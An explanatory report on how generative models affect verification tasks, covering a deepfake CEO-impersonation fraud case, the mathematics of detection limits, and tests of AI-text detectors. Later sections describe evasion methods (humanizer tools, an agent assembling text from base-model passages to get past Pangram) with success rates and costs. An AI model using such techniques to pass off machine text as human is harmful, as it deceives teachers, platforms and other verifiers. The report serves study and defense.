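# Which verification tasks favor attackers as generative models improve

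## What is being verified, and what would it mean for attackers to be favored?

A verification task is deciding whether a claim about origin, identity, integrity or conduct is true when evidence is limited and someone may be trying to deceive. Teachers, editors, bank clerks and website operators do this every day, and many of their habits rely on convincing fakes taking skill and time to make. Generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, audio and video, have made many fakes quick and easy to make, which badly weakens some checks but barely affects others.

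A criminal case from New York shows both kinds of check. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three people, arrested in Spain and Britain, over an alleged fraud of $129 million. No court has yet tried the allegations. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction, and then a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The caller told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated. WADK's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, an ABC News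 story carried by the radio station, lists losses from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company.

The lawyer could not serve as an independent check on the caller's identity, because the employee had gotten the lawyer's name from that same caller. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that one defendant kept a handwritten script for these conversations, meant to convince victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. This tactic needed no AI, and it kept victims away from the people who could have exposed the fraud however convincing the voice was.

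### The claims people verify

The employee needed to know whether a particular person was speaking. Other verifiers need to answer different questions, and a correct answer to one may not settle another.

| Claim | A typical check | What a true answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human made this | A teacher judges an essay | Which human, and with what help |
| This human made it | A clerk hears the chief executive's voice | Whether someone is deceiving the executive too |
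| It records a real event | An editor examines a video of an explosion | Whether the caption gives the right place and date |
| Nobody has altered it since | A court receives a recording | Whether someone staged the scene |
| A person is operating it | A ticket site screens a visitor | Whether the same person runs fifty other accounts |
| It will behave as it did in tests | A company prepares to deploy an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools | Whether the tests covered the situations that matter |

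People easily move from one of these claims to another. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes how this happens with a student's essay that resembles machine output. People conclude that a machine produced the text, then that the student used AI, and then that the student broke the rules. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. A student may clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, or may have used a grammar tool that the teacher allows.

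People can make the same mistake with photographs and video. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about which device or program made or edited it. It can support the claim that nobody has altered the file since. As Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, it does not prove that the content is true. For example, a genuine photograph with a false caption passes every technical test. How far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

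The claim "a human made this" is also vague. It could cover a writer who drafts alone and has a model correct the grammar, or one who takes an outline from a model and writes every sentence. Anyone who trains a detector must first adopt a rule for labeling such cases "human" or "AI". Schnell argues that the detector can then reproduce this rule almost perfectly, even though the rule has little to do with what the teacher wanted to know.

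The claim about an AI agent's conduct differs from the others because it concerns the future. Even with a complete and accurate record of how the agent was built and tested, a verifier would still have to predict how it will behave.

### Passive detection and authentication

Passive detection means judging whether something is fake from its content or behavior alone, without a mark, key or outside record. Examples include an employee listening for something odd in a voice and a program scanning an essay for chatbot phrasing. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, notes that forensic specialists use "passive" in roughly this sense and call methods "active" when they rely on recorded provenance.

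Authentication means checking for something an impostor should be unable to produce, such as a digital signature, a reply on a known channel or physical presence. A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. It is used "to detect unauthorized modifications to data and to authenticate the identity of the ..." (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*).

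A more lifelike voice model makes passive detection harder almost by definition, but it doesn't give an attacker the secret key needed for signing. The attacker still has to steal the key or trick its holder into signing, though a more convincing impersonation can make the trick easier. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator puts into its own output, also depend on a key, but they mark content as coming from that generator and don't authenticate content from other sources.

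Asking questions falls between passive detection and authentication. Schnell contrasts the detector, which gets only a finished essay, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, who tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging messages and can choose each question based on the last answer. The best adaptive interrogation is at least as informative as any fixed questionnaire, and may be much more so. But questions help only where the real person and the impostor would answer differently. Asking the caller to explain the transaction is still passive detection, because it only gives the employee more behavior to judge, whereas asking for a code word that the executive agreed on in person last month is authentication.

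Unaided people are poor passive detectors of AI-generated content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen of the studies, with 2,285 participants, reported explicit doubt that people did better than chance, while six, with 916 participants, reported the opposite conclusion. The studies differ too much to pool, and the most extreme results come from tiny groups, such as two expert poets who were both right about a poem. People did somewhat better with voices. Listeners in one study were right in 75% of trials, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to justify wiring millions of dollars. In one very small study of online conversation, accuracy was 85% when participants knew that their partner might be an AI and 52% when they did not, as is usually the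 case for fraud victims.

### Counting errors

Most automated detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. The true positive rate is the share of fakes flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Figures in *Who Writes What* (2025) for several older text detectors on RAID, a standard test collection, show how much the choice of threshold matters. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 47.3% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. At 0.5, Binoculars flagged none of the human texts, while GLTR flagged 99.3%. The same threshold can therefore produce very different false positive rates in different detectors. A true positive rate is of little use without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags every text will catch every fake.

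Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold in advance. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate, the usual measure for voice systems, is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. At an equal error rate of 2%, a bank's voice check would let in 2 of every 100 impostors and turn away 2 of every 100 real customers.

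Both can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the scores of genuine and fake items follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.95 and an equal error rate of about 12%. If the verifier can tolerate only 1% false positives, as a university might before accusing anyone, this detector catches half of the fakes.

False positives are also easier to measure than missed fakes, because researchers can run detectors on material that predates the generators. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses English web pages from 2019 to 2021, on which every flag must be a mistake. Two detectors both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million such pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Requiring two detectors to agree therefore removes many false accusations. On AI-written pages, however, the detectors' mistakes are related. Text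 that one detector recognizes easily tends to be easy for the other as well, so a second detector adds less against a fake that the first has missed.

No such archive exists for true positives in the field. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms low false positive rates on applications from before ChatGPT, but it can't report how many AI essays were missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. It relies instead on earlier tests with entirely machine-written text. Published true positive rates generally describe only fakes that researchers already knew were fake, so attackers' most successful work may be missing from the sample.

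### What a flag is worth

Even with accurate error rates, a verifier needs to know the base rate, the share of checked items that are fake, to work out how likely a flagged item is to be fake. Schnell gives an example of 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-generated, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so about 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

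If half of the essays are AI-generated, the same detector flags 4,750 of them and 250 human essays, so 95% of its flags are correct.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

odds that a flagged item is fake = odds before the check × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

In Schnell's example, the odds that an item is fake are 1 to 99 before the check. A flag from the detector multiplies them by 95 ÷ 5 = 19, which gives 19 to 99, again about 16%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 91%. When fakes are rare, a very low false positive rate therefore matters more than catching the last few fakes.

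If generators improve until the detector flags only 5% of fakes, the same share as of genuine essays, it will flag 5 fakes and 495 genuine essays. Only 1% of its flags will then be correct, no better than picking essays at random. Similarly, *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that once a scientific claim's convincing appearance is no longer evidence for it, the probability that the claim is true falls back to the base rate.

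### Three senses of attacker advantage

"Attackers are winning" can mean that no detector can work, that today's detector no longer works, or that attacking takes fewer resources than checking. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The claim that no detector can work is about the information limit, the best performance any detector could reach. This limit is set by how much the distributions of genuine and fake items differ, which is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any one event. As fakes come to resemble genuine items more closely, the limit falls, and neither better software nor more training data can raise it. But each limit applies only to a particular kind of evidence, so it changes if the verifier can observe a longer text, a second recording or a signed record.

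A detector can also perform well below its limit. NIST describes a constant cat-and-mouse game in which detectors often perform well only on specific generators, and Schnell adds that human writing also changes as writers adapt to the tools. Adaptation lag is the performance a detector loses because it was trained on older generators, and which retraining can recover. This suggests testing for lag by retraining the detector on the new generator's output. If performance returns, the problem was lag. If it doesn't, the limit may have fallen or the detector may be a bad one, and the experiment alone cannot distinguish the two.

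Cost can favor attackers even where detection is excellent. An attack is profitable when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. If a successful attack brings in $2.7 million, the amount the Rhode Island bank lost, and companies stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the average attempt still brings in about $2,700. That is probably far more than a cloned voice and a few phone calls cost. Defenders have to pay to check genuine requests as well as false ones, and NIST notes that checks relying on people take extensive labor at high cost.

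Attackers can be favored in one of these senses but not in another. An image detector that fails on this month's generator may recover after retraining, in which case the attackers' advantage was only temporary. A skilled examiner who spends an hour on each review may be able to identify nearly every fake, but a site that receives a million reviews a day can't give each one an hour. If a cloned voice became identical to the chief executive's, an employee in accounting couldn't detect the fraud by listening, but could still expose it in a few minutes by calling the executive's number in the company's own directory.

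## Does a perfect imitation make detection impossible?

Most fakes are imperfect copies. A detector's ability to catch them depends on how imperfect they are and how much material it has to examine. Researchers have proved that detection becomes impossible as fakes improve, and also that it is nearly always possible. Both results can be true because they assume different amounts of material.

### Total variation distance

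Suppose a detector looks only at how an essay opens. Among human essays, 10% open with a question, 20% with a quotation and 70% with a plain statement. Among machine essays, the shares are 30%, 10% and 60%. The event whose probability differs most between the two sources is "opens with a question", at 0.30 for machine essays and 0.10 for human essays, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.20. Half the sum of the three differences (0.20, 0.10 and 0.10) gives the same number.

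"The detector flags this essay" is also an event, so its probability can't differ between the two sources by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

A detector that flags every essay opening with a question catches 30% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If half of the essays come from machines, it is wrong 40% of the time. Schnell shows that the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the human and machine distributions. Here TV is 0.2, so no other rule based on whether an essay opens with a question does better.

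Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the inequality into a limit on AUROC. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1, and it can't rise above the line where the true positive rate equals the false positive rate plus TV. This rules out a triangle in the upper left corner of the square. Its two short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and therefore

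AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Lowest average error, equal numbers of each | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.99 | 90% |

The last row shows roughly the accuracy a university might want before relying on a detector. Catching 90% of machine essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two sources barely overlap.

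The AUROC formula gives an upper bound, and most pairs of sources stay below it. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a pair that reaches it, in which the machine sometimes writes things no human would write and never writes the most typical human texts. In the example of essay openings, the best possible AUROC is 0.625, while the upper bound is 0.68. The best detector always has an AUROC of at least 1/2 + TV/2, so it does better than guessing whenever the two sources differ at all.

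Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and generated images is zero, no detector can be right more often than someone who always guesses the more common class. If 90% of images are genuine, calling every image genuine is right 90% of the time, and no analysis of the images will improve on that.

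### What many samples add

The bound applies to whatever the detector examines, whether one sentence or a thousand. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a pessimistic reading of the bound overlooks this. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can often collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between a human's collection and a bot's approaches 1 exponentially fast as posts accumulate, provided that the TV for a single post is above zero. On the order of 1/TV² posts are enough, using the single-post TV, so halving that TV roughly quadruples the amount of text a detector may need.

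Suppose 55% of machine sentences and 50% of human sentences start with a subordinate clause. For one sentence, TV is 0.05 and checking for this feature gives an AUROC of 0.525, which is nearly useless. Over 400 independent sentences, a machine uses the feature 220 times on average and a human 200 times, with a standard deviation of about 10 for each. Counting these uses gives an AUROC of about 0.92. Over 1,000 sentences, the averages are 550 and 500, the standard deviation is about 16, and the AUROC reaches 0.99.

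Those are large amounts of text. A 1,000-word student essay might have 50 sentences, for which the same count gives an AUROC of about 0.69. Even with texts of 400 sentences, a verifier who tolerates only 1% false positives would catch little more than a third of the machine texts, rising to nearly 80% at 1,000 sentences.

Some gaps of the same size are much easier to exploit. If one machine sentence in 20 contained something no human ever writes, TV would again be 0.05, but 60 sentences would be enough to catch 95% of machine texts with no false positives.

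Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with continuations from several language models. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from about 0.5 on short passages to about 0.9 on long ones. In another test, a simple classifier scored 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two from the same source. This result is less convincing than the general trend with length, because if scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81. Something besides the extra passage probably helped.

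### When more text does not help

The verifier often has only a little text. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a limit on how quickly detection can improve as the text gets longer. For N independent pieces, the limit is AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)^(2N)/2, where TV is the gap between human and machine text for one piece. With a gap of 0.05 and five pieces, no detector can exceed about 0.70, regardless of how the two kinds of text differ.

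Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment several times. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for dependent samples, which requires more samples as the dependence gets stronger. But this version assumes that the text divides into groups that are independent of each other, and a single author's habits can affect all of them.

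Suppose the feature that appears in 50% of human sentences does so only on average, and individual writers vary around that rate with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Suppose the machine's rate varies just as much around 55%, depending on the prompt. More text from one author gives a more precise estimate of that author's rate, but a rate of 57% could easily belong to a human or a machine. AUROC therefore never gets much above 0.62, however long the text is. Samples from many prompts would help with the machine's variation, but a verifier checking one essay doesn't have them.

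Attackers can also change the text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tests several detectors on machine texts in which between 5% and 50% of the text has been replaced at random. The AUROC of Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, fell from 0.98 to 0.79 on average, and limiting the influence of extreme scores brought it back to 0.95. A simpler detector, based on how highly a language model ranks each word, fell from 0.95 to 0.07. An AUROC of 0.07 is far worse than guessing and means the detector consistently rated the altered machine texts as less suspicious than human ones. The two kinds of text could still be told apart, so someone who knew about the alterations could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.93.

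More sophisticated attackers may shrink the gap. Sadasivan and colleagues show that their bound also applies to a program that paraphrases machine text, with TV measured between its paraphrases and those that humans would write. Halving the gap in the worked example from 0.05 to 0.025 would raise the number of sentences needed for an AUROC of 0.92 from 400 to about 1,600. An attacker could also divide the posts among many accounts, so that no single account supplies enough text. When Chakraborty and colleagues had a program paraphrase machine texts, an existing detector's performance fell by about 15% but still improved with length. The loss was much smaller in tests with two independent passages from the same source. However, their paraphraser didn't adapt to the detectors.

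### Diverse writers

So far we have treated "human writing" as a single source, but Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft don't write from the same distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works out the consequences for a university that has one essay from a student and doesn't know how that student normally writes.

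Suppose that 10% of students write so much like the AI model that the total variation distance between each one's essays and the model's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays, because its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate on their work by more than 0.05. Even if it never wrongly flags anyone else, that is at least 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead limits each student's risk of a false flag to 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. This trade-off exists whenever some students write like the current model, even if AI models never improve.

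The percentages are illustrations, as Garland says, and nobody has measured the real ones. A TV of 0.05 for an individual is also a demanding condition. The student would have to produce nearly the same range of essays as the model, in nearly the same proportions, and most people's writing is probably more distinctive than that. A second version of the argument needs less. It compares the model with the pooled writing of a group, such as students working in a second language:

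the group's average false positive rate ≥ true positive rate − TV between the group's pooled writing and the model's

A group's pooled essays may resemble the model's output even if no single member's do, because individual quirks average out. The detector can't use those quirks because it isn't given the writer's identity.

It is hard to establish whether any real group is that close to a model. If a classifier separates the group's essays from the model's with accuracy *a*, on equal numbers of each, then TV is at least 2*a* − 1. But a classifier's failure doesn't show that TV is small, since a better one might succeed. Schnell compares two studies that illustrate this. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them. Yang Jiang and colleagues then built detectors specifically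 for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test, and separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native speakers. The second result shows that a high false positive rate for a group can come from a poor detector, though it doesn't refute the first, because the essays were different. It also shows that Garland's trade-off may matter little where the detector suits the task.

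### A gap that no efficient detector can find

Total variation distance (TV) doesn't measure how hard a difference is to compute. Language models choose words at random using probabilities they calculate, but computers normally produce this randomness from a short starting number, the seed. With a 128-bit seed, a model can give at most about 3 × 10^38 different answers to a given prompt. These are a tiny share of the texts a human could write, and a human is extremely unlikely to write one of them. So the TV between the model and a human is almost 1, and a detector that could try every seed would be almost perfect.

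No computer could try them all. In response to researchers who raised this objection to their bound, Sadasivan and colleagues define a computational version of TV that counts only differences an efficient test can find. If the random number generator is cryptographically strong, an efficient test can't distinguish its output from true randomness by more than a negligible amount. The AUROC bound then holds almost unchanged for efficient detectors, with TV calculated as if the model used true randomness. A difference between the two distributions therefore doesn't imply that anyone can exploit it.

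Limits on computation can also work against the forger. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. A person can easily write this text by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A language model that writes from left to right has to factor the number after stating it, which is thought to be infeasible for large enough numbers. A detector only has to multiply the factors to check them.

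### Do better models shrink the gap?

The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that TV falls as models improve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) treats lowering TV as the purpose of training language models, and concludes that detection works only until they get close enough to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues explicitly call this premise an assumption. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and from four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In both cases, larger models had smaller TV. For GPT-2, however, they first had to group the whole vocabulary into five categories. Grouping can hide differences but not create them, so the true TV could be larger and might not follow the same trend.

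There is a theoretical reason to expect that a model trained to match a body of text will produce text increasingly hard to tell apart from it. Training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Cao and Vempala prove that any test able to distinguish the model's text from the training text can also be used to lower the loss, by making the model less likely to write the text that the test picks out. If a somewhat larger network can't lower the loss appreciably, no such test exists, at least among tests up to a chosen size that use a limited stretch of text. Nobody has to know the tests in advance, because minimizing the loss works against all of them at once.

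The theorem has important limitations. It concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind most current chatbots, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss. The required network size grows moderately with the length of the stretch, but the bound on computing time grows exponentially.

A low loss per token also may not guarantee that a whole document is hard to detect. *Uncertainty in Authorship* relies on Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's total excess loss over a perfect predictor across all tokens. If the excess is 0.01 per token, measured in natural logarithms, a text of 300 tokens has a KL of 3. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.22, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.2, the excess would have to be below 0.0003 per token, and lower still for longer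 texts.

Most people use assistants, which are base models (models that only continue text) with further training. This post-training rewards answers that people rate highly, whether or not a human would have written them. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of model continued the same human texts, and the commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that detection falls as base models get larger, which is consistent with the premise. But base-model text can still differ from human text in ways that a commercial detector misses. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text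 Detection* (2025), a research detector was 97% accurate on text from a base model of moderate size.

So a model can become more useful while its writing becomes easier to recognize. This doesn't help defenders much if attackers can choose their model, since they will prefer one that is good enough for the job and whose writing is close enough to genuine writing.

### When detection is asymptotically impossible

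Detection is asymptotically impossible if the best achievable AUROC approaches 1/2 as generators improve. Because that AUROC always lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, this happens exactly when TV approaches zero. The TV in question is between everything the verifier would observe if the item were genuine and everything the verifier would observe if it were fake. For detectors with limited computing power, the computational version of TV takes its place. In practice, this requires four things:

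1. The generators that attackers use converge on the genuine source, for the particular people and situation the check concerns. Merely getting closer is not enough. If the gap levels off at 0.05 per sample, many independent samples will still reveal it.

2. The amount of evidence doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. With *n* independent samples, the gap per sample has to shrink faster than 1/√*n*. Shrinking faster than 1/*n* always suffices.

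3. The verifier can't obtain other evidence that the generator fails to match. If the verifier can ask questions, the answers have to match under every possible line of questioning. A signature made with a secret key, or a call to a number already on file, breaks this condition even if the imitation is perfect.

4. What the attacker wants doesn't give the fake away. Someone with a flawless copy of a chief executive's voice still has to ask for the money. If real executives almost never request secret transfers, genuine and fraudulent calls remain far apart in TV even when the voices are identical.

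## Can AI-written text be recognized from the text alone?

The best commercial detectors nearly always catch text that a chatbot wrote in response to an ordinary request, and they almost never flag human writing. They work from the text alone, without a watermark. Language models write far better in 2026 than they did in 2023, so improvements in models don't necessarily make their text harder to detect.

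### How text detectors work

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect texts known to be written by humans or machines and train a neural network to tell them apart, without having to specify how they differ. Pangram works this way. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested it, its developers also repeatedly search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it on those to push the false positive rate toward zero.

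Other detectors use the probabilities that a language model gives to each token of a text. They often summarize these probabilities as perplexity. A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gave its tokens a typical probability of 1 in 20. Chatbots favor likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.91 using perplexity alone. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how much two models' predictions differ on it, so that an unusual topic doesn't by itself make a text look human.

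Probability-based detectors need no labeled examples, but they fail when machine text isn't especially predictable. For *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two recent models rewrite 38 passages by US government agencies in a stereotypical AI style, with abstract nouns, long sentences and frequent use of "Furthermore". Binoculars and a similar detector both had AUROCs below 0.4, so they tended to rate the AI versions as more human than the originals.

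Trained classifiers can rely on incidental features of their training examples. Chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones, for example, so a classifier could score well by measuring length. Baidya and colleagues matched the lengths to prevent this. Their best classifiers still had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on text like their training data, but did worse on text from another source. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found that the features driving a classifier's decisions differed markedly between two standard test collections. A high benchmark score may therefore show only that a detector can separate human from AI text within one collection.

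### Independent tests

Tests by outsiders on other texts are better evidence. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and matching passages written by four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones.

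Epoch AI ran a similar test in mid-2026 with newer models. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any as AI. Of 297 AI passages written from simple prompts, Pangram caught all and GPTZero missed two. In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither detector misclassified any of the 200 human and 200 AI texts.

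The detectors did worse when Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a real author and asked them to imitate the author's style. Pangram then missed 10% of the AI passages and GPTZero missed 11%. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter.

Even with no false positives among the 495 passages, a true rate as high as 0.6% would still be plausible if the passages were independent. That could mean 300 false accusations among 50,000 honest essays. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a larger test in which Pangram flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, and *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports no false positives among 9,687 English documents written by humans. Either result lowers the plausible maximum to about 0.03%, or 15 essays in 50,000, though student essays may be harder to classify than web pages. One of the twelve researchers on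 the second study works for Pangram's maker.

Desai and colleagues also show that better language models can help defenders. They asked 72 models who wrote a given text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so 94% of the time. On the full collection of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the general models that matched Pangram, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

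Short texts remain difficult, especially for probability-based detectors. None of the three tested in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) caught 80% of machine texts at any length from 10 to 200 tokens. The simplest would need an estimated 1,100 tokens, or several handwritten pages, to reach that rate. Thresholds also don't carry over between lengths. One set to give Binoculars a 5% false positive rate on 200-token texts gave 29% on 10-token texts. Trained classifiers handle short texts better. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words in any genre.

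### What the detectors recognize

Chatbots have a recognizable style. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that they used nouns made from verbs, such as "destruction", 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. They also used present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often as people, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, as in a GPT-4o sentence that begins "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". Base versions of the Llama models used such constructions at rates closer to human ones, which suggests that the style comes from post-training.

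Xu and colleagues tested commercial detectors by having the base and assistant versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, continue the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages. On average, GPTZero and Pangram rated the base model's continuations 96.7% and 98.8% likely to be human. For the assistant version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. Since the assistant is the base model with further training, that training must account for the difference. After the researchers trained the assistant again on ordinary web pages, its text regained much of the lost human-likeness, even though the training didn't use a detector.

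Detectors largely recognize the style that post-training produces, so the training that makes chatbots more useful also makes their prose easy to spot.

Base models are hard to use, however, because they don't follow instructions. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, only 7% of the stories that a base model wrote on request were coherent. The study used an agent running on Claude Opus 5 to plan each answer and assemble most of it from passages written by a base model. The share of text that Pangram attributed to AI fell from 77% to 24% on average, but the results varied greatly by task.

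| Task | Attributed to AI: agent alone → with base model | Quality score (out of 1) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 100% → 6% | 1.00 → 0.89 | $0.06 → $1.70 |
| Following precise instructions | 97% → 23% | 0.96 → 0.94 | $0.08 → $1.01 |
| Answering from a supplied document | 13% → 3% | 0.82 → 0.88 | $0.11 → $0.98 |
| Health questions | 100% → 66% | 0.70 → 0.62 | $0.13 → $3.60 |

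The cost rose up to 30-fold, which would matter to someone producing a million fake reviews but little to a student writing one essay. Health answers remained fairly detectable because the agent was instructed to put accuracy first and often couldn't find usable passages. Simpler methods failed. Telling the agent to avoid the telltale signs of AI prose raised the average share attributed to AI to 82%, and letting it check its drafts with Pangram lowered the share only to 75%, in a smaller sample.

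It isn't yet clear whether this weakness exists because detectors haven't yet adapted or because the text carries too little information to identify it as AI-written. Pangram's developers describe base-model text as outside their detector's scope, so the obvious experiment is to retrain it on such text, which may still improve detection considerably. Some base models are already easier to detect than others. Pangram labeled 11 of 30 continuations by Qwen3-8B as AI, but only 1 of 30 by the larger OLMo-2-32B. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers included a lot of machine-written text in its original training data. If that practice spreads, newer base models may be easier to recognize, but attackers can keep using the old ones they have downloaded.

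### Rewriting to avoid detection

Asking an ordinary chatbot to reword its own text does little to hide that AI wrote it, because the new version has the same style. In Xu and colleagues' tests, simple paraphrasing barely helped text evade either commercial detector. When they had a specially trained version of GPT-4.1-nano rewrite texts ten times, the texts soon looked clearly machine-written and stayed that way. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain paraphrasing made text easier for a probability-based detector to flag.

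Companies also sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. Their success depends heavily on the tool, the detector and the date. When StealthGPT rewrote Jabarian and Imas's AI passages in 2025, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a different tool, Undetectable AI, on research abstracts, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten abstracts.

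But in the public humanizer leaderboard results that Wang and colleagues examined in October 2026, seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average probability of only 13% of being human-written. The best tool, WriteHuman, reached 96%. The texts, settings and detectors differed from those in the earlier test, so the comparison is loose, but the results are consistent with detectors catching up with particular tools while others pulled ahead.

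Detectors can recover at least some of the accuracy they lose to humanizers, which are tools that reword AI text to evade detection. A table reproduced in *one pager brief on pangram labs*, a LessWrong post, shows that the detector Pangram caught 73% of humanized texts before its developers trained it on humanizer output and 94% afterward. Because retraining removed most of the loss, it was adaptation lag in the strict sense.

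Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues checked whether rewrites from 11 commercial tools preserved the original numbers, names and phrases in quotation marks. Each tool altered or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained them. Changing many of the quoted phrases did little harm, since they were only examples, such as sample lines for asking for a promotion. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The tools that evaded detection best weren't clearly worse at preserving facts, so better tools might avoid much of the damage.

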